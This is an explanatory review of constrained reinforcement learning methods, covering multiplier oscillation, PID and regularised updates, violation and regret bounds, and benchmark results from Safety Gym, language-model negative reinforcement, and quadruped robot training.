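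| Policy | 10 per bump | 12.5 per bump | 15 per bump | 20 per bump above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 |
| best permitted mixture | 76.25 | 75 | 73.75 | 81.25 |
| careful | 76 | 75 | 74 | 80 |
| slowest | 59 | 58.75 | 58.5 | 60 |

The mixture is never the single best policy when the robot is penalized for every bump, but it is when the robot is penalized only for the excess over the limit, with any weight above 12.5. *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) proves a general version for a problem where an algorithm chooses between controllers. A policy that violates the limit can gain at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. If rewards and costs lie between 0 and 1 and some policy stays $\delta$ below the limit, that multiplier is at most $1/\delta$.

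But a designer can't attach this penalty to individual steps, because whether a bump is penalized depends on the robot's average number of bumps across all its shifts. The ordinary equations of reinforcement learning require a reward for each step, so they don't work directly with this penalty.

This obstacle disappears when the limit is zero. The expected number of failures can't be negative, so it equals the excess over zero, and a fixed penalty on each failure penalizes exactly that excess. There is also no allowance of failures to use up by mixing a safe policy with an unsafe one. Massiani and colleagues describe their problem as essentially an ordinary decision process inside the set of states from which failure is avoidable.

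The bound of $1/\delta$ doesn't help when the limit is zero, because no policy can stay below zero. The theorem therefore needs other assumptions for this case, including that the outcome of an action doesn't depend on chance. Suppose instead that a robot can work at a safe distance from a cliff edge, and that moving closer by an amount $x$ earns $x$ extra points but brings a probability $x^2$ of falling. With a penalty $p$ for a fall, its expected gain is $x - px^2$, which is highest at $x = 1/(2p)$. A penalty of 1,000 therefore leaves a one in four million chance of falling. A larger penalty reduces the risk, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

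## Does training on accumulated violations settle down?

In the two-room task, the multipliers never settled, and the robot met its requirements only on average over time. Training on accumulated violations often swings like this. A robot may break its limit repeatedly while it learns, and its designer can't be sure which of its many policies to keep. Some researchers have tried to damp the swings with ideas from control engineering, while others have changed the mathematical problem so that training has a single point to settle at.

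### Why a running sum overshoots

A multiplier keeps rising as long as the agent exceeds its limit, even if the excess is shrinking. It therefore peaks when the cost falls back to the limit. By then the multiplier is too large, which sets off the cycle of falling and rising costs described earlier. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recorded this cycle in a simulated four-legged robot, with the multiplier lagging a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

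The simplest example has one parameter $x$, which should be exactly zero, and no loss or reward. The Lagrangian is then the product $\lambda x$. Because $x$ can miss its target in either direction, $\lambda$ may be negative here. With a step size of 0.5, each round makes two updates from the old values:

$$x \leftarrow x - 0.5\,\lambda, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda + 0.5\,x$$

| Round | $x$ | $\lambda$ |
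|---|---|---|
| start | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1.38 |
| 4 | −0.44 | 1.50 |
| 5 | −1.19 | 1.28 |

The multiplier peaks in round 4, after $x$ has passed zero, and by round 5 $x$ is further from its target than at the start. Each round multiplies $x^2 + \lambda^2$ by 1.25, so the two values spiral outward. With a step size of $\eta$, the factor is $1+\eta^2$, so a smaller step slows the spiral but doesn't stop it.

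In *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization*, Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues (2024) recommend updating the multiplier first and using its new value to update the model. This adds almost no computation, and earlier work showed that it keeps the values bounded on problems of this kind. In the example, $x$ then stays within about 1.03 of zero, but it circles the target without reaching it.

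Most real problems also have a loss, and its curvature can act like friction. Stooke and colleagues build on a 1988 result by Platt and Barr, who proved that a continuous version of these updates converges if the sum of the loss and the weighted limit curves upwards in every direction. The product $\lambda x$ is linear in $x$, so it has no curvature to provide friction. Even with friction, training can swing back and forth many times before it settles.

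### Adding terms from control engineering

Control engineers would recognise the multiplier as integral control, which sets the strength of a correction by the accumulated error. They often add a proportional term, which depends on the current error, and a derivative term, which depends on how fast the error is changing. The combination is PID control. Stooke and colleagues apply it to the multiplier:

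$$\lambda = \max\big(0,\ K_P\,\Delta + K_I\, I + K_D\,\partial\big)$$

Here $\Delta = J_C - d$ is the signed violation, and $I$ is its running sum, which can't fall below zero. The term $\partial$ is the rise in cost since the last update, or zero if the cost fell. Setting $K_P$ and $K_D$ to zero gives the ordinary multiplier.

The table compares the two rules using the costs from the earlier example, a limit of 25, $K_I = 0.01$, and no derivative term.

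| Episode | Cost | Running sum only | With $K_P = 0.02$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| 2 | 45 | 0.55 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 30 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.55 | 0.45 |

With the proportional term, the multiplier starts high and falls as the agent improves, while the ordinary multiplier is still rising in episode 3. The running sum is still needed because the proportional term is zero when the agent is exactly at the limit, where the agent usually still needs some weight on costs.

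The derivative term can raise the multiplier before a violation. If the cost rises from 20 to 24 in episode 5, the agent is still within its limit, but with $K_D = 0.05$ the rise adds 0.20 to the multiplier.

In the example with $\lambda x$, a proportional term with a weight of 1 adds $-0.5x$ to each update of $x$. The value of $x$ then swings to −0.56, back to 0.24, and on towards zero. Stooke and colleagues show that, in a continuous version of training, the proportional term either adds friction or leaves it unchanged.

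Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move towards goals or buttons among hazards. The ordinary multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the tasks, and the proportional term damped most of these swings. To score safety, they added up every excess over the limit during training, without subtracting anything for periods below it. The proportional term improved this score on all four tasks they examined in detail, over a wide range of $K_I$.

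Raising $K_I$ alone also damped the swings, but it lowered reward. The weight then jumped between its extremes, so the robot spent many updates learning only about cost or only about reward. The proportional term kept the weight steadier. In one task, adding the derivative term removed the remaining overshoot.

The right settings also depend on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies every reward by 10, the multiplier also has to become 10 times as large, which takes longer with the same settings. Stooke and colleagues correct for this by rescaling the cost gradient to match the length of the reward gradient. Training then went almost identically when they scaled the rewards by 0.1, 1 and 10.

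In an appendix to *Sauté RL*, Sootla and colleagues independently tested PID control and reported no significant difference from an ordinary multiplier, even after considerable tuning. On a task with a simulated car, both methods earned the same reward. The average cost was lower with PID control, at 13.7 compared with 16.7, but 1% of episodes cost more than 83 with it, compared with more than 64 without it. Sootla and colleagues used a proportional weight of 0.1 for this task, while Stooke and colleagues mostly used 0.25 or 1, which may explain part of the disagreement.

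### Lowering the weight before the limit is reached

Sohrabi and colleagues extended the idea from robots to ordinary neural networks. Their method, νPI, leaves out the derivative term and smooths the proportional one. If $e_t$ is the signed violation, the update is

$$\xi_t = \nu\,\xi_{t-1} + (1-\nu)\,e_t$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_t + \kappa_i\, e_t + \kappa_p\,(\xi_t - \xi_{t-1})\big)$$

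The last (proportional) term compares the current violation with its recent average. With $\nu = 0$ there is no smoothing, so the comparison is with the previous violation. When the violation in the table above falls from 20 to 5, the running sum adds $0.01 \times 5 = 0.05$, and the proportional term subtracts $0.02 \times 15 = 0.30$. The multiplier falls by 0.25, even though the agent is still over the limit, because it is improving quickly.

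This explains why some standard training techniques make the problem worse. Momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, usually speeds up network training. Sohrabi and colleagues prove that applying it to a multiplier is equivalent to using νPI with a *negative* $\kappa_p$, so the multiplier rises faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing.

The first test of νPI used a classifier that had to separate two kinds of iris by a fixed margin. Of the methods tested, only νPI had multipliers that converged to the right values. But every method that didn't diverge classified all the flowers correctly, so the oscillations did no visible harm to accuracy.

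Overshoot did more harm in an image classifier that could use at most 30% of the units in each layer, because a layer that falls below the limit loses capacity for no benefit.

| Multiplier update | Units used, compared with the limit | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|
| running sum | 5.2 to 27.8 points below | 84.1% |
| running sum, reset to zero once the limit is met | 0.0 below to 1.2 above | 85.3% |
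| νPI | 1.7 below to 0.1 above | 86.2% |

Resetting the multiplier almost solves the problem here, but when measurements are noisy, one lucky measurement can wipe it out while it is still needed. With νPI, raising $\kappa_p$ too far leaves the network slightly over the limit.

Noise also mattered in a third test, where a classifier trained on census data had to give positive predictions at the same rate to ten groups defined by race and gender. Without smoothing, the proportional term amplified the noise and training became unstable. With smoothing ($\nu = 0.99$), accuracy on the training data was 92.4%, compared with 89% for the running sum. Both methods reduced the largest gap in positive prediction rates from about 20% to about 1.7%.

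*Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (2025) proves that PI control has the same effect as the augmented Lagrangian method, which dates from 1969 and adds a multiple of the squared deviation from the limit to the usual Lagrangian. The older method's guarantees therefore also apply to PI control.

The arch-shaped problem from the previous section shows why the squared term helps. With the right multiplier, the correct solution was at the top of the arch, so gradient training moved away from it. Adding $\tfrac{c}{2}(\sin x - 0.6)^2$ with $c$ above about 2 turns that point into the bottom of a dip, where training can settle. A larger $c$ makes more solutions reachable but the problem harder to solve numerically. The equivalence holds only if the model takes a single gradient step between multiplier updates. Otherwise, the paper recommends using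 the augmented Lagrangian directly.

### Weak and strong violation

Even when training oscillates, it can look safe if high and low costs cancel out. Suppose that the costs of four successive policies differ from the limit by +5, −5, +5 and −5. There are two ways to add up these deviations:

$$\text{weak violation} = \sum_k \big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = 5 - 5 + 5 - 5 = 0$$

$$\text{strong violation} = \sum_k \max\big(0,\ J_C(\pi_k) - d\big) = 5 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 10$$

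If this pattern continued for a million episodes, the weak violation would never exceed 5, but the strong violation would reach 2.5 million. An upper bound on strong violation is also an upper bound on weak violation, but not the other way round.

Which measure matters depends on whether the harm can be offset later. A data centre that uses too much power on Monday can make up for it by using less on Tuesday, but a car that hits a wall can't undo the damage by driving carefully the next day. In *Primal-Dual Representation Learning for Low-Rank Constrained MDPs*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call the two measures soft and hard, and associate the soft measure with budgets and long-run averages.

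Theorists measure lost reward in a similar way, using regret, the total shortfall from the reward of the best policy that stays within the limit. A policy that breaks the limit can earn more than this best policy, and its negative regret then offsets the shortfalls of cautious policies. Strong regret counts only the shortfalls.

Both kinds of violation use each policy's *expected* cost, so even a strong violation of zero allows single episodes to exceed the limit.

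### Why early guarantees covered only an average

*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) proves bounds for agents that learn in an unknown environment with finitely many states and actions. Two of its algorithms use linear programming, a standard method for optimising a weighted sum under linear limits. Before each episode, the agent computes the best policy under favourable but plausible estimates of the environment. Over $K$ episodes, the strong violation and strong regret grow at most in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$, apart from logarithmic factors.

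These calculations become impractical in large environments. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and 10 steps per episode, the more precise algorithm must solve for about 100 million unknowns before every episode. Efroni and colleagues therefore also analysed two algorithms with multipliers that need less computation. They proved $\sqrt{K}$ bounds for these too, but only for weak violation and weak regret. Whether multiplier methods could have a strong guarantee remained open.

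The delivery robot shows why the question was hard to answer. Suppose it uses its fast policy on one shift in sixteen and its careful policy on the rest. In each cycle of sixteen shifts, the fast shift is 1.5 bumps over the limit and each careful shift is 0.1 under. The weak violation returns to zero after every cycle, while the strong violation rises by 1.5, reaching 150 after 1,600 shifts. Neither policy solves the problem on its own, although their average over the cycle does.

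Drawing a saved policy at random for each run requires storage, and it meets the limit only on average over the draws. The policy drawn may therefore break the limit badly, as Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*. A last-iterate guarantee avoids this problem because it applies to the final policy that training produces.

### Giving training a single point to settle at

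Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, gave the first positive answer to the open question for an efficient algorithm of this type. They add two terms to the Lagrangian:

$$L_\tau(\pi,\lambda) = L(\pi,\lambda) + \tau\Big(\mathcal{H}(\pi) + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda^2\Big)$$

$\mathcal{H}(\pi)$ is the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its actions are. The policy maximises $L_\tau$, so this term rewards it for keeping some randomness. The multiplier minimises $L_\tau$, so the squared term pulls it towards zero. The multiplier's update becomes

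$$\lambda \leftarrow (1-\eta\tau)\,\lambda + \eta\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big)$$

kept between zero and a maximum. Old violations now fade, as they did in the version of Feasible Learning with slack.

Entropy breaks the tie between the delivery robot's two policies. Each multiplier now has one best probability of using the fast policy, and that probability changes smoothly with the multiplier. Training can therefore settle on a random mix of the two policies instead of jumping between them.

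The fading causes a small error. Once training settles, the two parts of the update must balance, so the cost exceeds the limit by $\tau\lambda$. With $\tau = 0.01$ and a multiplier of about 12.5, the robot has 0.625 expected bumps per shift instead of the limit of 0.5. A smaller $\tau$ reduces this error but also weakens the damping.

Müller and colleagues balance these effects and prove that the strong violation and strong regret grow at most in proportion to $K^{0.93}$. This is the first proof that an efficient multiplier method won't keep violating its limits by the same amount forever, but the guaranteed improvement is slow. Halving the bound on the average violation per episode would take about 20,000 times as many episodes.

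Müller and colleagues' algorithm did much better in practice. In a small random environment with 5 states, 5 actions and 5 steps per episode, the ordinary multiplier method kept violating its limit while theirs settled down. The ordinary method looked better when episodes under the limit could cancel out violations in others. Müller and colleagues chose the settings by experiment, because the theorem's settings would have needed many episodes to show a benefit.

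Müller and colleagues also report that a higher learning rate made the ordinary method oscillate faster but didn't make the swings smaller. But Stooke and colleagues found that a higher rate did reduce the swings. A likely reason for the difference is that Stooke and colleagues raised only the multiplier's rate, whereas the method Müller and colleagues tested uses one rate for both the policy and the multiplier.

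### A safety margin that shrinks

Regularisation leaves the policy slightly over the limit, which can be corrected by training with a stricter limit. If the delivery robot trains with a limit of 0.375 instead of 0.5, the error of 0.125 brings it back to about 0.5. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) uses this idea in an algorithm called FlexDOME. The margin between the two limits is wide at first, when the agent has learned little about the environment, and shrinks as the agent learns more.

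They prove two bounds for each episode $t$ after an initial period. In simplified form, these are

$$\text{violation}_t \le \max\big(0,\ E_t + a\,\tau_t - \epsilon_t\big)$$

$$\text{lost reward}_t \le E_t + b\,\tau_t + c\,\epsilon_t$$

$E_t$ depends on how far the current policy and multipliers are from the regularised solution, $\epsilon_t$ is the margin, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are constants. The margin reduces the violation but increases the lost reward. Earlier methods used a margin whose *total* offset the total error, which is enough for weak violation. For strong violation, a large margin in one episode can't make up for a small one in another, so FlexDOME's margin has to cover the error in almost every episode.

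The margin and $\tau$ both shrink in proportion to $t^{-1/6}$, so in the millionth episode they are a tenth of their initial size. Adding up the lost reward over $T$ episodes gives a strong regret of order $T^{5/6}$. The strong violation stays nearly constant, growing at most by logarithmic factors.

The next table compares these bounds after a million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. It includes a 2024 method by Kitamura and colleagues, which also has a last-iterate guarantee, and several methods with a $\sqrt{T}$ bound, which do not.

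| Method | Strong violation | Strong regret | Increase in training needed to halve the average violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues | $T^{0.93}$: 380,000 | $T^{0.93}$: 380,000 | about 20,000 times |
| Kitamura and colleagues | $T^{6/7}$: 139,000 | $T^{6/7}$: 139,000 | 128 times |
| methods without a last-iterate guarantee | $\sqrt{T}$: 1,000 | $\sqrt{T}$: 1,000 | 4 times |
| FlexDOME | near constant | $T^{5/6}$: 100,000 | 2 times |

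FlexDOME has by far the lowest bound on violation, but its bound on lost reward is 100 times that of the $\sqrt{T}$ methods. That trade-off may be worthwhile for a system that controls anaesthesia, one of Zuo and colleagues' examples, but not for one that recommends films.

The proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode of the initial period, and the length of that period grows at least as fast as the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. With 5 steps, the factor $5^9$ alone is about 2 million episodes. A "near constant" bound eventually stops growing, but it is not necessarily small, and it may not be useful for the first million episodes.

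The theorem also assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, and that at least one policy meets every limit with some margin. The agent doesn't have to know that policy, unlike in methods that start from a safe one. But FlexDOME caps its multipliers at a level that depends on the margin, so the designer needs some idea of how large it is.

Zuo and colleagues tested FlexDOME in random environments with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, over five runs. Its violations stayed near zero, while two other methods kept accumulating violations. When the limit was fixed, FlexDOME earned slightly less reward than Kitamura and colleagues' method. Without regularisation, the severe oscillations returned.

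However, these tests used a margin 100,000 times smaller than the theorem's, because the theorem's margin was too large to be practical. The results suggest that the design works in small problems, but the guarantee doesn't cover the version that was tested.

### Faster convergence of the final policy

In October 2026, Lu and colleagues greatly improved how fast a final policy is known to approach the solution. They measure how many policy gradients an algorithm must compute before the policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and of every limit. The method of Müller and colleagues needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{10}$ when it knows the environment, while the new multiplier method needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^{3.5}$. For an error of 0.1, again ignoring constants, that is about 3,000 gradients instead of 10 billion. The comparison is rough because the older result is for episodes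 of fixed length and the new one is for discounted rewards with no fixed end.

The improvement comes from a closer analysis of how well the policy tracks the multiplier. With entropy in the objective, each value of the multiplier has exactly one best policy. An algorithm could compute that policy accurately before every change to the multiplier, which needs only about $1/\epsilon^2$ gradients in total but makes each round cumbersome. Lu and colleagues show that one policy step per round is enough if the multiplier moves slowly and the first policy is close to its target. Each target is then near the previous one, so the policy stays close to it. With $n$ steps per round, the exponent of $1/\epsilon$ is $2 + 3/2^n$, so adding a second step lowers it from 3.5 to 2.75.

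Many earlier proofs assumed that the agent could start in any state, which is unrealistic for most tasks. The new proof doesn't need this assumption, and it allows several limits. After Lu and colleagues had tuned all the methods, the algorithm converged faster than five earlier ones in small simulated problems, and it did not oscillate.

These results cover only where training ends and don't bound the violations during training. The main theorems also assume that the algorithm can evaluate each policy exactly.

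Zhou and colleagues, also in October 2026, study violations during learning in environments with infinitely many states. Their agent sometimes tries random actions to learn a compact description of how the environment behaves. If only the policies it recommends count, the strong violation grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{K}$. When the random actions also count, the best balance they find between violation and lost reward gives a bound of $K^{7/8}$ for both. After a million rounds, $\sqrt{K}$ is 1,000 and $K^{7/8}$ is about 178,000, so nearly all of the violation the second bound allows comes from exploration.

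## How much violations teach, and what limits cost in performance

The guarantees in the previous section mostly depend on measuring a policy's cost accurately during training. Real agents have to estimate that cost from experience that must include violations, so an agent that commits fewer violations has less to learn from.

### Rare violations are hard to measure

Suppose a landing controller crashes in 1 landing out of 1,000, and its designers estimate this rate $p$ by counting the crashes in $N$ simulated landings. The standard error of their estimate, as a fraction of the rate itself, is

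$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}$$

$Np$ is the expected number of crashes, so a standard error of 10% requires about 100 crashes, or about 100,000 landings. The same precision requires only 900 landings if the crash rate is 1 in 10, but about a million if it is 1 in 10,000.

Training usually has far less data between updates. Suppose the controller's true crash rate and the limit are both 1 in 1,000 landings, and the multiplier changes after every 100 landings. About 90% of these batches contain no crash, so the controller seems to be within its limit and the multiplier falls slightly. Most of the others contain one crash, which is ten times the permitted rate, so the multiplier jumps. The updates are right on average, but no single batch gives a useful estimate. Even a batch of 1,000 landings has a 37% chance of containing no crash.

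An agent that stays within a limit also gets less information from the cost signal. A robot that passes 1 centimetre from a wall has the same cost of zero as one that passes 1 metre away, so the cost gives no reason to prefer the wider gap until the closer robot hits the wall. Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that agents with neither a model of the environment nor a store of past experience "must continually experience unsafe events in order to learn about them".

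### Information about nearby states

When a robot hits an obstacle, a yes-or-no cost records only the collision, so the agent has to learn through more collisions whether the same move would have been safe a few centimetres further back. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) replaces this cost with a measure of how the policy would behave throughout a region of risky states.

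The method starts from simple rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". The robot's state consists of 11 laser distance readings and the distance and direction of its goal. The rule applies to every state in which the front reading is below 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the distance at which the robot can still turn away at full speed. The violation value is the share of these states in which the policy would drive forward. If that share is 40%, the training procedure subtracts 0.4 from the reward. If it later falls to 10%, the penalty falls to 0.1, whereas a yes-or-no penalty for a collision would still be 1.

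Software can calculate this share exactly, but the problem is NP-complete, and the calculation took an average of 157 seconds in tests by Marchesini and colleagues. They instead pick random states from the region, run each through the policy network and count how often it chooses the forbidden move. For ten partly trained policies and three rules, the exact method gave an average of 76.5%, while a sample of 100 states gave 76.0% in about 0.05 seconds. The robot doesn't have to visit any of these states, so the extra information requires no extra collisions.

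The rules may miss some dangers, so when an action leads to a collision, the software adds a rule against the robot repeating it in a small region around the state where the collision happened.

The table gives results from a simulated environment that the policies had not seen in training. The robot could pass through obstacles, so it could reach more goals by ignoring them.

| Training method | Goals reached | Cost of collisions |
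|---|---|---|
| reward only (PPO) | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| penalty for each collision | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| penalty based on the violation value | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| multiplier | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The robot reached 20% more goals with the violation value than with the ordinary penalty, and its cost was 30% lower. The multiplier method had a similar cost but reached only a third as many goals. These figures come from the best policy in each training run. In an exact check of the final policies in two training environments, policies trained with the violation value had a violation value 8% lower than those trained with the ordinary penalty when the obstacles were fixed, and 30% lower when they moved. Some improvement is unsurprising, since training penalised this value directly.

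The method needs people who know the robot well enough to write the rules. Marchesini and colleagues did not test it with camera images, where "close in front" is much harder to define. The automatic rules also forbid only one action each, but a robot in a corner may have to avoid several.

*Verifying Online Safety Properties for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Marzari, Cicalese and colleagues, 2025) later gave the sampled estimate a probabilistic guarantee. Sampling works well here because each sample takes little compute. With 10,000 random states, the standard error is at most half a percentage point, however large the region is.

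### Learning which actions are allowed

A graded violation signal can also train a separate model of the permitted actions. A more common approach is to replace each forbidden action with the nearest permitted one. If a motor's maximum torque is 10, the robot applies 10 whether the policy outputs 12 or 13. A small change in the output then has no effect, so the gradient is zero and provides no information about how to improve the policy. Finding the nearest permitted action can also be slow when several limits interact.

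A normalising flow can avoid these problems. It is a neural network that turns random numbers into actions through a series of reversible steps, which lets the designer calculate how likely each action is. The designer defines a target distribution in which actions that break the limits are unlikely, then trains the flow to approximate it. For example, if two motors may together use at most 10 units of power, settings that use 9 units could be likely, settings that use 11 much less likely, and settings that use 20 almost impossible.

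This training doesn't require a collection of permitted actions, which may be hard to gather when few actions qualify. The agent then learns to choose the flow's input instead of the action itself, and most inputs lead to permitted actions. In several control tasks, the method produced far fewer violations than the best earlier methods, with similar or better performance.

If the limits depend on the state and nobody can write them as a formula, a model can learn the violation signal from the environment, but only after the agent has committed some violations.

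### Learning from wrong answers alone

A system can learn a great deal from its failures when they are common and harmless. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained language models to solve mathematics problems by penalising wrong answers and ignoring right ones.

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. Each probability comes from a score, and training changes the scores. When the model has chosen token $y$ in an answer that turns out to be wrong, the update is proportional to

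$$-\pi_y(1-\pi_y)\ \text{ for the chosen token}, \qquad +\pi_v\,\pi_y\ \text{ for every other token } v$$

where $\pi$ is a token's probability. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the first leads to a wrong answer. Its score changes by −0.24, while the others change by +0.18 and +0.06. The penalty lowers the chosen token and raises the others in proportion to how likely the model already thought they were.

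Rewarding a right answer has a different side effect, which is that it lowers the scores of the other tokens, even any that would have led to another correct solution. If the second token leads to the right answer, its score rises by 0.21, and the others fall by 0.18 and 0.03.

The formula also protects basic skills such as grammar. A token with a probability of 0.99 changes by only about 0.01 when it appears in a wrong answer, so training on arithmetic mistakes doesn't erase the model's ability to write sentences.

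Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 7,500 problems from the MATH data set. The model wrote eight answers to each problem, and software checked the final results. The table shows how many test problems it solved in a single attempt and how many at least once in 256 attempts. PPO and GRPO are standard algorithms that use both right and wrong answers. AIME is a competition with harder problems.

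| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| both, with right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

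On MATH, training on wrong answers alone produced 93% of PPO's gain in single-attempt accuracy. It also preserved the model's ability to find a solution in many attempts, which training on right answers alone reduced. The AIME results are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so the difference between 46.7% and 53.3% is two problems.

Zhu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, after switching off the mode in which it reasons at length before answering. Training on only its wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0% with one attempt per problem, almost the same as its score with the mode on (94.5%). The model did not improve when trained on only its right answers.

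The training signal disappears once the model stops making mistakes on a problem, just as it does once a model stops violating a limit. Zhu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because the model doesn't become overconfident about problems it has already mastered. But performance dropped noticeably when they trained on wrong answers alone for hundreds of steps. Including right answers, at a tenth of the weight given to wrong ones, prevented this. They tested only Qwen models, which were already strong at mathematics, and only rewards that marked a whole answer right or wrong.

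The strength of these models probably explains much of the result. The larger one could already solve nearly 97% of the MATH problems in 256 attempts, so making wrong answers less likely mostly made right ones more likely. A penalty would help much less if a model had a thousand equally likely guesses and only one was right. There were also many failures to learn from, since the untrained model got more than a third of single attempts wrong. A controller that crashes once in 1,000 landings has neither advantage if it hasn't already learned a safer way to land.

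*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites a finding by Hamdan and Yuret that near misses give a much stronger learning signal than random wrong answers. It therefore proposes training a separate model to write wrong answers with plausible reasoning, for use in further training.

### What agents gave up in Safety Gym

Limits can also reduce the reward an agent earns. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) was an early attempt to measure this with a set of simulated tasks, which Stooke and colleagues later used to test PID control. Ray and colleagues trained three kinds of robot to reach goals, press buttons and push boxes, with few or many hazards, making 18 tasks in all. The layout changed in every episode, so the robots couldn't memorise a safe route.

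The limit was an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. The table shows averages over all 18 tasks, relative to ordinary PPO. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) is an older reward-driven algorithm. The middle column shows how far the final policy exceeded the limit, and the last column covers every unsafe step in training.

| Method | Final reward | Final violation | Unsafe steps during training |
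|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The multiplier methods almost met the limit and took about a quarter as many unsafe steps during training, but they lost roughly 70% to 75% of the reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) kept more reward, largely by breaking the limit. This result contradicted earlier experiments by Achiam, who worked on both studies. Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to stay within the limit to approximation errors and infer that the new tasks were harder. They also left out the learned warning of approaching danger that Achiam and colleagues had used.

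Some of the lost reward is unavoidable, because a robot that goes around a hazard takes longer than one that drives through it. But some of it reflects poor learning. For a simple robot that only steers and moves forwards or backwards, TRPO with a multiplier kept about 40% of the reward that TRPO earned without limits. For a four-legged robot, it kept 8%, and PPO with a multiplier earned nothing. Without limits, the four-legged robot could learn to walk, so the difficulty seems to have been learning to walk and to be safe at the same time. Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand and caution that the results may not show each method at its best.

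Some researchers recommend measuring safety by the average cost over all of training, because every unsafe step carries risk, even when the total cost stays within the limit. However, as with weak violation, safe periods can offset dangerous ones. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that many benchmark studies compare only the reward and cost of the final policy, which leaves out violations during training.

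### A limit that cost no speed

A more recent experiment found almost no loss of reward. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong (2025), in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need*, trained a 60-kilogram four-legged robot to walk forwards without tilting more than about 10 degrees. Their method, ROGER, shifts weight from the reward to the penalties as the robot approaches its limits, before it violates them.

For each limit $\tau_j$, the method makes a cautious estimate $R_j$ of the robot's tilt at that point in its stride, allowing for the variation in recent episodes. It then calculates

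$$\Delta = \min\Big(1,\ \sum_j (R_j/\tau_j)^2\Big)$$

The reward for speed gets a weight of $1-\Delta$, and the penalties share the remaining $\Delta$ in proportion to their terms in the sum. Suppose the estimated sideways tilt is half its limit and the estimated forward tilt is a quarter of its own. The terms are then 0.25 and 0.0625, so speed gets a weight of 0.69, sideways tilt 0.25 and forward tilt 0.06. If either estimate reaches its limit, the weight on speed falls to zero.

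The penalties depend on the size of the tilt, so the robot gets information without having to break the limit. The weights also respond without the delay of a multiplier.

The next table shows simulation results from runs of 500 training episodes each. Constraint-rectified policy optimisation (CRPO) switches from improving reward to reducing penalties whenever the policy exceeds a limit by more than a set tolerance.

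| Training method | Final speed | Tilt during training |
|---|---|---|
| speed only | about 0.6 m/s | more than 30 degrees at times |
| fixed penalty, after tuning | about 0.3 m/s | 3 violations in 25,000 steps |
| CRPO | about 0.3 m/s | none in 25,000 steps |
| ROGER | 0.6 m/s | 1 violation in 50,000 steps |

An ordinary multiplier method also let the robot tilt by about 20 degrees. ROGER's final speed was not significantly different from that of the robot trained for speed alone, and it was about twice that of the other two safe methods. (Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong describe the gain as 50%, which doesn't match these speeds.)

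The evidence that the methods differ in speed is stronger than the evidence about which is safest, because one violation in 50,000 steps and none in 25,000 are too few to compare. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong also fitted a smooth curve to the recorded tilts and used it to estimate ROGER's probability of a violation at around $2\times10^{-12}$%. The observed rate of one violation in 50,000 steps, or 0.002%, is a billion times higher, so the curve is evidently unreliable this far from most of the data.

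They also trained the real robot from scratch. It completed five trials of almost an hour each without falling and kept its tilt below the limit throughout. By episode 250 it was walking at 0.3 metres per second, about the same as in simulation at that stage. It also learned to walk on loose gravel, on a lubricated surface and with an added load. Its first attempts on a field of uneven steps failed, and it succeeded only after starting from a stepping motion that lifted its feet higher.

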